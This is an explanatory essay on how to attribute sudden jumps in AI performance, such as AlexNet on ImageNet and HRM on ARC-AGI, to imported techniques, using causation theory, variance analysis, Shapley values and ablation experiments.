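# Attributing a jump in AI performance to an imported technique

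## What counts as a jump, and why its possible causes arrive together

Attributing a jump in AI performance to an imported technique means claiming that a sudden improvement in one field happened because researchers adopted a method that had already worked in another. Such claims are common in the history of AI. People usually credit deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many stacked layers of simple numerical units, with the advance in image recognition in 2012, the defeat of a top Go professional in 2016, and the progress in predicting protein structures in 2018 and 2020.

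Besides the imported method, the winning team usually had faster hardware, a bigger dataset or more people than its predecessors, and quite often it had never worked on the problem before. Anyone who wants to forecast the next jump, or repeat the last one, has to know which of these differences caused the improvement, because a laboratory that copies the method without the hardware may see no improvement at all.

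A performance jump is an improvement on some measure that is much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. An imported technique is a method that succeeded in another field before anyone applied it in this one. Fields have no official borders, so people can disagree about whether some techniques count as imports.

A rival factor is anything else that changed at the same time and could explain the jump. One is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system (training compute) or run it afterwards (run-time compute). Another is data, meaning the number and quality of the examples a system learns from. Effort is the people, hours and money that a team spends on the problem, while skill is what those people know how to do, such as getting an unstable network to train. The last rival factor is a new entrant, an organisation that had not worked on the problem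 before, as opposed to an incumbent, which had. A new entrant tends to bring its own hardware, staff and habits, so several rival factors often change at once when it arrives.

### Measuring a jump in years

"Much larger than the earlier trend" needs a number. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offers one way to get it in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt advances in technologies from ships to superconductors. The study measures a jump by how many years sooner the result appeared than would be expected from the earlier trend.

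AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the recipe. Work out the average rate of progress up to the last record, divide the new advance by that rate, and subtract the time that really passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new system reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that actually passed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century of ordinary progress at once has a jump of zero.

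AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more a substantial discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a large one. If a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it, the discontinuity also counts as "robust". Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. That share is inflated because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, but jumps of this size do occur in real technologies.

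### Image recognition in 2012

The standard example of a jump in AI performance comes from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Entrants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could offer five labels per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports that the best entry mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto reduced the error to 16.4%, while the next best entry scored 26.2%. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, created the Toronto program, later named AlexNet (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

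This looks like a textbook discontinuity. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three, four or six years, well short of the ten-year bar. The three answers come from three ways of scaling the error. A fall from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than halving an error of 2%, so AI Impacts thinks the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error more likely to move in a straight line than the raw percentage. The contest results are enough to redo the sum:

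| Scale | Progress 2010–11 | Progress 2011–12 | Worth, at the earlier rate | Less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 ÷ error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |

These figures are weak evidence. The "earlier trend" is one year of progress between two points, and AI Impacts says the shape of the curve before AlexNet is ambiguous. The result also depends heavily on luck. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.3% instead of 25.8%, the same AlexNet result would be an eleven-year jump even on the raw scale, enough to put AlexNet on the list of discontinuities.

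AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was 9.4 points, compared with about 2.4 expected from the trend. That makes it a performance jump in the sense defined above, though not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. The jump doesn't seem to be specific to one year's test images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports a 17.0% error rate for a network tested on the 2010 images, where the best published error had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.7%.

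### What came with AlexNet

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over every part of an image and learns from examples what the filters should look for. Its leading competitors used visual features designed by hand and learned only how to sort images by those features. This difference in technique was obvious, but AlexNet also differed from its competitors in many other ways.

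Hardware is one possible cause of the jump. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. OpenAI, in an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI results, estimates that the training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and notes that few people in machine learning used GPUs before 2012. The University of Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects was an exception. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, it had trained its classifier, one of the older hand-designed kind, on a GPU. The team's best score for labelling images that year was 31.0%. GPUs were therefore available to teams using the older methods, and having one was not enough to produce the jump.

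The role of data is harder to judge. ImageNet was far larger than earlier collections of labelled photographs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call it the "essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper. But all the contestants trained on the same images, which had been available since 2010, so the dataset alone can't explain why Toronto beat the others in 2012, though it may well explain why nobody had managed the same thing in 2005.

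The abstract of the AlexNet paper compares an error of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, but the 15.3% came from a set of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger release of ImageNet with 15 million images. The fair figure to compare is 16.4%, which came from averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's own data. A single network had an error of 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the averaging doesn't give AlexNet an unfair advantage.

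The Toronto team also used two methods to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training images instead of learning what they have in common. Dropout gives each unit in certain layers a 50% chance of being switched off for each training image, so no unit can depend on particular others. Data augmentation makes extra training examples by cropping, mirroring and recolouring the originals. Whether these methods are part of the imported technique or rival explanations for the jump depends on the claim. Dropout can count as part of the technique if the claim credits "deep learning", but not if it credits convolutional networks in particular, because dropout was a recent invention, partly Hinton's own, that also worked in other kinds of network.

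The people changed too, as no Toronto team appears in the contest tables for 2010 or 2011. The University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it until it beat its competitors. He was very good at this work, and there is no record of what the other teams' systems would have achieved if he had spent a year on them.

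### How far the technique had travelled

Convolutional networks predate 2012. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported training them on GPUs and getting the best published results on handwritten digits (0.35% error) and on two collections of small object images. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 0.23% error on digits and 0.54% on photographs of traffic signs, where human subjects made twice as many mistakes. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) dates the group's win in a traffic-sign contest to 2011. Schmidhuber led the group and has an interest in the priority claim, but the order of events isn't in doubt, because the 2012 paper came out months before AlexNet's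 win.

So the technique had a track record. The weight that record deserves depends on how much of the technique was imported, and we can distinguish three degrees.

Researchers can import a method without changing it. Cireşan and colleagues took the network design and image preparation they had developed for digits, retrained the networks on handwritten Latin letters, and beat the published results by a factor of 1.5 to 5. A jump like this is the easiest to credit to the technique, because little other work was done.

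A method can also be adapted, with its core intact and a good deal of new engineering around it, and some of the credit for the result then belongs to that engineering. AlexNet is an example. The traffic-sign networks took images of 48 by 48 pixels and chose among 43 signs, whereas AlexNet took patches with about twenty times as many pixels and chose among 1,000 categories. This required splitting the network across two GPUs, switching to a type of unit that trains several times faster, and reducing overfitting with the techniques described above.

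Finally, researchers can build a largely new method around a borrowed idea. Cireşan and colleagues trace the layout of their networks to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to edges in a small patch of the view and others pool those responses. Because that work supplied only a general idea and no working program, success in the new field is weak evidence for anything that happened in the old one.

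AlexNet can reasonably be called an import, although digits, traffic signs and holiday photographs arguably all belong to the same field. If they do, AlexNet was just a bigger version of something that already worked, and compute and data deserve more of the credit. But according to Krizhevsky and colleagues' prologue to the reprint, most computer vision researchers of the time assumed that a network learning only from labelled examples would never cope with objects in natural photographs. Their account may be self-serving, but it fits the contest tables, which show that until 2012 the winners all used hand-designed features.

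### Why the causes cluster

Techniques, chips, datasets and people mostly arrive in the same years, for reasons that have little to do with coincidence. This makes it harder to attribute a jump in performance to any one of them.

Some methods do not work below a certain amount of compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues say neural networks disappointed in the 1980s because deep ones needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, trained networks to tell apart 3,755 Chinese characters using some 939,000 images. This took a few days on GPUs, and they estimated that it would have taken more than a year without GPUs. Nobody runs that experiment on the slow machine, so an analyst who wants to compare a technique alone with the same technique plus compute will find that most systems using the technique alone were never built.

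Hardware also helps determine which ideas researchers take seriously. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its competitors. Her main example is deep neural networks, which lost at first and won later. By 1989, researchers had paired convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training them. But the ordinary processors of the day handled instructions largely one after another and were slow at the large matrix multiplications that such networks require. GPUs do many simple operations at once because computer games require it. When researchers repurposed them in the 2000s, an approach that had languished for decades suddenly looked promising.

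If Hooker is right, "the technique caused the jump" and "the chips caused the jump" are partly the same claim, because people chose to import the technique that suited the chips. Her essay is part position paper and part history, and she concedes that it is hard to model what would have happened to an idea if only the hardware had been different. The Amsterdam entry counts against stronger readings of her argument. That team had a GPU and an established method, but its performance did not jump, which suggests that the choice of technique still mattered once the hardware was available.

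Success also attracts money, which arrives together with people and machines. The 2013 ImageNet contest drew 24 teams, Russakovsky and colleagues report, against 21 in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. Google bought the company founded by the three researchers behind AlexNet. In OpenAI's data, the compute used for leading results doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. The winning ImageNet error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at around 5%. This later progress can't be attributed to any one of these changes alone.

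Three people built AlexNet with two gaming cards in 2012, before large budgets reached the field, so money is not a serious rival explanation for that jump. It becomes one when the technique moves to another field, because by then the technique has a reputation and a well-funded laboratory is likely to be the one importing it. As a technique becomes better known, its effect therefore gets harder to separate from the effect of funding.

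AlphaGo, built by Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Several possible causes of its jump in performance arrived together. AlphaGo adapted convolutional networks from image recognition and combined them with the tree search that Go programs already used. DeepMind was also new to computer Go, and it ran AlphaGo on far more hardware than earlier programs had used.

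AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It came first in CASP, the field's blind assessment, in 2018 and again in 2020, by a much wider margin. The 2018 version adapted convolutional networks to protein data, while the 2020 version had a largely new design that borrowed attention, a mechanism familiar from language processing.

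## What it means to say that a technique caused a jump

The claim that convolutional networks caused the 2012 jump in image recognition could mean several things. It could mean that error rates would not have jumped that year without the networks, or that the jump would still have come without them, but later. It could also mean that the networks accounted for a definite share of the improvement, perhaps six of the 9.4 percentage points, while graphics processors, data and a year of careful adjustment accounted for the other 3.4.

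People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. To show that the jump would not have happened without the technique, an analyst has to find out how well the older method would have done with the same hardware, data and hours of work. Researchers can sometimes still test this by building a system that uses the older method with those resources. To show that the jump would have come later, the analyst has to know which other methods were close to working and how fast they were improving. No experiment settles that, so the evidence is historical: rival contest entries, unpublished prototypes, and the judgement of specialists, such as their estimates of how long the result of AlphaFold 2 would otherwise have taken.

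A claim that a technique caused a certain share of a jump is the hardest to establish. The analyst has to know the score with the technique alone, with the rival factors alone, with both, and with neither. The separate effects also have to add up to the total jump. If they don't, as is often the case, more measurement won't determine the shares.

### Counterfactual dependence

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. When two events c and e both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred, a relation called counterfactual dependence.

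To explain when such an "if" sentence is true, Lewis ranks possible worlds (all the ways things might have gone) by how closely they resemble the real one. "Without the technique there would have been no jump" is true if some world that lacks both the technique and the jump is more like the real one than any world that has the jump without the technique.

For AlexNet, it is hard to decide which world is closest. In one candidate, the Toronto team doesn't enter the contest. The best score in 2012 is then the runner-up's, which was slightly worse than the winning score of 2011, so there is no jump. This is good evidence that the jump depended on Toronto's entry, but weaker evidence that it depended on convolutional networks, because removing the entry also removes the methods against overfitting and Krizhevsky's year of work. A fairer test of the technique is a world in which the same three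 people spend the same year working on hand-designed features with the same two GPUs, but nobody knows what they would have scored.

Lewis's theory gives a reason to prefer the fairer test, because the closest world normally follows real history until just before the event in question and then differs as little as possible. The people, chips and images therefore stay the same, and only the method changes.

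Holding the past fixed also keeps us from crediting a technique with the effects of whatever made its adoption possible. Suppose nobody had trained large convolutional networks in 2012. If we assume this would have been because fast GPUs didn't exist, we will conclude that progress would have been slower everywhere, and we will wrongly credit the networks with the effects of the chips. Lewis makes the same point with a barometer. If its reading had been higher, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. An imported technique can likewise be a sign of what caused progress without being a cause itself. If only rich laboratories adopt it, its presence is evidence of more money, whether or not the technique itself has any effect.

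"Would not have happened" is also too strong for research, where a lot depends on luck. Krizhevsky might have given up or never found settings that worked, and another team might have happened to find a much better set of hand-designed features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how Lewis later allowed for chance by saying that an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. It is easier to defend the claim that a jump would have been much less likely without a technique.

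### When another method was ready

Counterfactual dependence can fail to identify a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot caused the death, but the death does not depend on it, because the other assassin would have shot the dictator if she hadn't.

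Lewis solves this by defining a cause as something linked to its effect by a chain of dependences. The death depends on the first assassin's bullet in mid-flight, because the second assassin has already held back by then. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin taking aim. Each link holds even though the death would have happened anyway, and no such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

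The solution fails if the back-up never stops. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. The smashing doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's is right behind. Research is usually more like this case than the assassins' case, because a team working on a different method doesn't stop the moment a competitor begins, and its result may arrive six months after the winner's.

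For a claim about a technique, the back-up has to be a different technique. Cireşan's group was already training convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet, and if the Toronto team had not entered ImageNet, that group or another might have entered one a year or two later. This reduces the Toronto team's importance to the history of image recognition, but not that of convolutional networks. If several teams reach the same result at about the same time using the same technique, the advance may have depended entirely on that technique, even though people often conclude from the timing that the advance was bound to happen.

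One way to handle the problem of Billy's rock is to treat the time of an event as part of its identity. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later, and that would have been a different event. Lewis objected that this counts far too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time of death and so becomes one of its causes. The objection is weaker for jumps in AI performance, because an improvement counts as a jump partly because of how quickly it happens. If the same improvement had taken five years, it might not have been a jump.

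Lewis's theory from 2000 gives timing more weight, because it counts one event as influencing another if changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. The encyclopedia reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when the forest burns, but common sense calls it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. A technique that brings a result forward by six months is similar. It caused the result to come early, but "this technique solved the problem" is an exaggeration if another method was about to solve it.

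Robert Northcott, whom the encyclopedia cites as a dissenter, argued in 2021 that back-up causes are no reason to stop defining a cause by plain dependence. His view seems hard to accept in the case of the assassins, but it suits someone deciding which research to fund. That person needs to know how much worse things would be without the technique, and they would not be much worse if a substitute was nearly ready.

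The size of a jump in years doesn't measure how many years the technique saved. AI Impacts' figure of three to six years for AlexNet compares the result with the earlier trend, but progress without convolutional networks might not have followed that trend. Older methods might have improved faster once more teams had GPUs. They might also have been near their limit, and the runner-up's score in 2012 is slight evidence of that. Convolutional networks could therefore have saved well under three years or well over six.

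### A necessary part of a sufficient bundle

Lewis's test is to remove one factor and look at the result. The philosopher Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), looks instead at what the factor had to combine with. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Together, the short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were enough to cause the fire, but the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit.

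Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition of a result P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Here X is the rest of the bundle, and Y is every other bundle that would have produced P.

With AlexNet, A is the convolutional network, while X includes the GPUs, the labelled images, dropout and a skilled person with a year to spend. Y is anything else that would have brought the error down to 16.4%. According to Mackie, "A caused P" usually implies four things, and an analyst can check them one at a time:

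- A belongs to some bundle that is sufficient for P and would not be sufficient without it.
- A was present.
- The rest of the bundle, X, was present too.
- No other sufficient bundle that leaves A out was present.

The AlexNet paper establishes that the network and the rest of the bundle were present. The contest table is good evidence that no other sufficient bundle was present, since no other team came within nine points. It is still unclear whether the rest of the bundle would have been enough without the network. The Amsterdam team used a GPU in 2011 and did not jump ahead, which suggests that it would not have been enough. But Amsterdam had only one piece of Toronto's bundle, so the comparison leaves considerable doubt.

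Mackie's account is attractive because nobody has to know the whole bundle. An analyst can be confident that the convolutional network was a cause without knowing whether dropout was. The account also handles some cases with a back-up cause. In Mackie's example, Smith and Jones commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent other men to commit. Smith and Jones still caused it, because the other men never went and so the other bundle was incomplete. Mackie admits that the ordinary idea of a cause is unclear when two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same instant. An analyst would face the same problem if two laboratories used different methods to reach the same record on the same day.

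Mackie adds that a cause is always relative to what he calls a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is about people in general. But it can't be the answer if the question is about people who have all been exposed to the virus, because it doesn't distinguish those who fell ill from those who stayed well.

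All the competing teams had ImageNet's photographs, so the photographs don't explain why the Toronto team won. They do help explain why nobody built such a program in 2005, when the dataset didn't exist. Krizhevsky and his co-authors can therefore credit the dataset without contradicting anyone who credits their network.

Mackie's condition does not rank the members of a bundle. The flammable material caused the fire in the same sense as the short-circuit did, and Lewis likewise declines to say what makes one cause "the" cause. So "the technique caused the jump" and "the chips caused the jump" can both be true. People who argue over these claims usually want to know which cause mattered more, so they need the idea of each cause's share of the jump.

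### Why there may be no shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin explains why this idea often fails. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it is equally absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes and how many to his environment.

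In the case of the mortar there is an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on how much of the other is present. An invented example shows what this does to the credit for a jump. Suppose a field's old method, on its old computers, scores 50 on some test. A new entrant arrives with an imported method and much more compute, and scores 85. Suppose too that somebody later builds the two systems that history skipped:

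| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 55 |
| New method | 60 | 85 |

The score rises 35 points, from 50 to 85, after a system gets both a new technique and more compute. To measure the technique's contribution, one analyst puts the old method back into the finished system. The score falls to 55, so the technique seems to have added 30 points. Another analyst removes the extra compute instead, sees the score fall to 60, and concludes that compute added 25 points. The two estimates add up to 55 points, which is 20 more than the whole jump.

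Other analysts start from the old system. Adding the new method raises the score from 50 to 60, and adding the new compute raises it from 50 to 55. On this reckoning the two contributions are 10 and 5, and 20 of the 35 points have no explanation. Those 20 points are the size of the interaction:

interaction = 85 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 20

These gains appear only when both factors are present. The first pair of analysts counted them twice because removing either factor eliminates them. The second pair did not count them at all because adding either factor alone does not produce them. Neither pair made a measurement error. Researchers have measured such interactions among real innovations in language models.

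The same table shows that whether a factor was necessary depends on which score we are explaining. Reaching 80 requires both the new method and the new compute. To reach 58, the new method is enough on the old computers, and the new compute makes no difference. Either factor alone is enough to reach 54, so when both are present neither is necessary, as with the two bullets. An analyst can therefore make a technique look indispensable or redundant by choosing a different score to explain.

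*Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, distinguishes how much each cause contributed to an effect from how much difference each cause made. When gravity and an electric charge both pull on a particle, we can calculate each force separately, so there is a fact about what each contributed. With genes and environment, or a method and the computers it runs on, there may be facts only about the difference each makes. The four scores in the table are of this second kind. They give the effect of changing the method at each level of compute, but there is no further fact about how the 35 points divide between method and compute.

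### What surveys of many systems can add

If one case gives no shares, it is natural to look at many. Statisticians have a standard tool for this, the analysis of variance, which divides up the differences between cases instead of the result of any single case. Lewontin discusses it for genes and environments, but the equation has the same shape for techniques and compute:

score − average score = effect of technique + effect of compute + interaction + chance

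The effect of the technique here is how far systems that use it score above or below the overall average, and the effect of compute is defined the same way. The analyst then calculates how much of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is associated with each term, which produces what looks like a set of shares.

Lewontin's criticism is that these shares depend on which cases happen to exist. The invented example makes this easy to see. Leave the four scores exactly as they are, ignore chance, and change only how many laboratories are in each cell of the table:

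| Laboratories surveyed | Technique | Compute | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half use the new method, half have new compute | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Half use the new method, 90% have new compute | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% use the new method, half have new compute | 20% | 75% | 5% |

In all three surveys, laboratories with new compute are no more likely than others to use the technique. The technique explains 87% of the variance in one survey and 20% in another, although it has the same effect in both. When nearly every laboratory has the new compute, compute can explain few of the differences between them, so the technique explains more. When nearly every laboratory uses the technique, compute explains more. The technique may therefore appear to be the cause of the jump in a survey taken soon after it is introduced, while compute may appear to be the cause in a survey taken after everyone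 has adopted the technique.

The shares also don't predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that half of the laboratories use the new method and 90% still have the old compute. The variance of their scores is about 65. If every laboratory then gets the new compute, the variance rises to 225, even though one source of difference is gone, because the gap between the two methods is 30 points on new compute and only 10 on old.

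Lewontin thinks an analyst should want the full list of results for every combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. The two-by-two table of scores is a small example. Full lists are rare even in biology, but Lewontin shows part of one from experiments on fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes raised at three temperatures. Some chromosomes that do well at one temperature do badly at another. Likewise, a method could lose to its competitor on small computers and beat it on large ones, and then we couldn't say which method was better without saying how much compute was available.

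The exception is a technique that adds the same number of points at every level of compute. The effects of the technique and of compute are then additive, so each has a share of the jump that doesn't depend on who took part in the survey. Lewontin warns that finding only a small interaction in a study doesn't justify assuming additivity. In the second survey above, the interaction accounts for 4% of the variance, but it adds 20 points for a laboratory that adopts both the method and the compute.

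Additivity also depends on the scale, and researchers disagree about whether to measure progress by raw error or its logarithm. Suppose a program has an error of 40%. A new technique alone would halve it, as would more compute alone, and the two together would reduce it to 10%. In percentage points the two factors interact, since each removes 20 points alone but together they remove only 30. On a logarithmic scale each factor is worth one halving and the pair is worth two, so they don't interact and each gets half the credit.

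Not all philosophers accept that a single outcome can't be divided into shares among its causes. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday practice of calling one thing more of a cause than another. One of his examples asks which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. That case is easy because tonnes of waste add up, as bricks do. He also mentions the Covid-19 death toll, to which countries, politicians and policies all contributed, and this is much closer to the case of a jump in AI performance. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees with Lewontin that a single case can't be divided into shares, and reports that this view is widely accepted for genes and environment. Northcott thinks one factor may account for more of the variation across a whole population than another, but argues that the analysis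 of variance is a poor way to measure this.

### Dividing the gain anyway

Sometimes people need to divide the credit for a jump even if there is no natural way to do it. A laboratory may have to split a bonus, or a historian may want one number for a table. Game theorists have worked on a similar problem since 1953, when Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide what a group of players earns together. His answer is now called the Shapley value. Applied to a jump, it gives each factor the average amount that factor raises the score when the factors are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

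The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula. With n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that includes i. Here |S| is the number of factors in S, v(S) is the gain over the old system when exactly those factors are present, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S are added first and i is added next.

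The invented example has two factors, so they can be added in two orders. The gain is 10 from the technique alone, 5 from compute alone and 35 from both together.

| Order | Technique adds | Compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Technique first | 10 | 25 |
| Compute first | 30 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

With only two factors, the procedure gives each one its solo effect plus half of the interaction. The technique's share is 10 + 10 = 20 and compute's is 5 + 10 = 15, which add up to 35.

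The case for this rule rests on a proof. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the conditions, or axioms, that the value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- Null player: a factor that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the final score is the sum of two tests, a factor's share of the total is its share on one test plus its share on the other.

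The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four for every possible set of gains. Efficiency alone rules out both simpler methods, since removing factors one at a time gave 55 points and adding them one at a time gave 15.

The proof assumes a fixed list of factors, but the analyst chooses that list. Suppose we split "compute" in the example into chips and the software needed to run them, and that neither is any use without the other. The scores haven't changed, but there are now three factors and six orders. The technique's share falls from 20 points to 16.7, and the chips and software get 9.2 each, or 18.3 together. Compute now gets more credit than the technique, only because the analyst counted it as two factors. Splitting the technique into convolution, dropout and data augmentation could shift the shares again.

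A more basic objection is that the average includes histories that could not have happened. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's expected worth to a coalition "formed at random". But techniques and computers don't arrive at random. Large budgets came to deep learning because it had already succeeded, so the budgets could not have come before the success. Some combinations don't even make sense, such as dropout added to a system that isn't a neural network.

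Part of this objection has a good reply. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a gain, not a description of how the gain came about. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects. The orders are a way of calculating the value, and the calculation requires only a score for each combination of factors. A researcher can often measure those scores long afterwards, for example by running the old method on modern chips, even if nobody could have done so at the time. It also isn't a problem that the combination never occurred. Every counterfactual describes something that never occurred, and Lewis allows even small breaches of the laws of nature in the worlds he compares.

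But the reply doesn't justify giving every order equal weight. If the technique had to come first, its share is 10 points and compute's is 25. If compute had to come first, the technique's share is 30 and compute's is 5. Even for AlexNet, the real order is unclear. Convolutional networks are much older than GPU training, but in the ImageNet contest a GPU appeared a year before the winning network did. Averaging the two orders gives the technique 20 points and compute 15, which is a reasonable way to divide a reward but combines answers to two different questions.

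It is less useful for deciding what to do next. In the example, a laboratory that already has the new compute can expect to gain 30 points from adopting the new method, and a laboratory with the old compute can expect to gain 10. Neither will gain 20, so the four scores are more useful to both than the shares.

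## Removing or replacing the technique: ablation

In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the change in performance. In the invented example, only two of the four scores were available from the historical record, 50 for the old system and 85 for the new one. The analyst got a third score, 55, from an ablation that put the old method back into the finished system.

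For a system that learns, a full ablation has five steps:

1. Fix the training data, the compute and the test, so that only the chosen part can differ.
2. Take the part out, or put something else in its place.
3. Train the altered system from scratch, because a network that trained with the part has learned to rely on it.
4. Train both versions several times with different random seeds. A seed determines a network's starting values and the order in which it sees its examples, and changing it can change the final score.
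5. Compare the averages, and check that the gap between the two versions is larger than the spread among runs of the same version.

Most of the published experiments below skip or only partly follow at least one of these steps. Compute is especially hard to hold fixed, because removing a part usually makes a network smaller and reduces the compute it uses. If the altered network scores lower, the reduced compute may account for some of the drop. An equal score is more convincing, because the network reached it with less compute.

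The second step allows three experiments. Removing a part shows whether the system needs anything there. Replacing it with a plain equivalent, such as the method everyone used before, shows whether the system needs this technique in particular, which is usually what people mean when they credit an imported technique. The experimenter can also replace it with a dummy that resembles the technique but lacks the ingredient thought to produce the gain, like a sugar pill in a drug trial. If the dummy improves the score almost as much, most of the gain came from something other than that ingredient.

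### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They took its central idea from the brain, which processes information at several speeds. In HRM, a slow module plans, a fast module works out the details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. HRM is the loosest kind of import, a largely new method built around a borrowed idea.

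HRM has only 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet it scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each task in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The paper's headline claim was that the model's brain-inspired design produced this result.

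The most thorough test of that claim is *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. ARC Prize first ran HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public tasks. Nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty, so some drop was likely, though nine points is on the high side. ARC Prize would have expected a model that was merely overfitted to the public tasks to score 10% or less. Most of HRM's performance was therefore real, so it made sense to ask where it came from.

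ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an equal-parameter transformer, the standard design behind language models, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. It also used less compute, which ARC Prize says may explain part of the gap. Both differences favoured HRM, so the hierarchy probably contributes less than five points.

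A much larger effect came from a part that gets little attention in the HRM paper. HRM drafts the output grid, then repeatedly feeds the draft back into itself and revises it until a learned rule stops the process or it reaches a limit. Allowing one refinement during training added 13 points compared with none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score on the public tasks. The learned stopping rule added only a few points over always making 16 passes. An earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop, so if HRM's score comes from an imported technique, the loop is a better candidate than the hierarchy.

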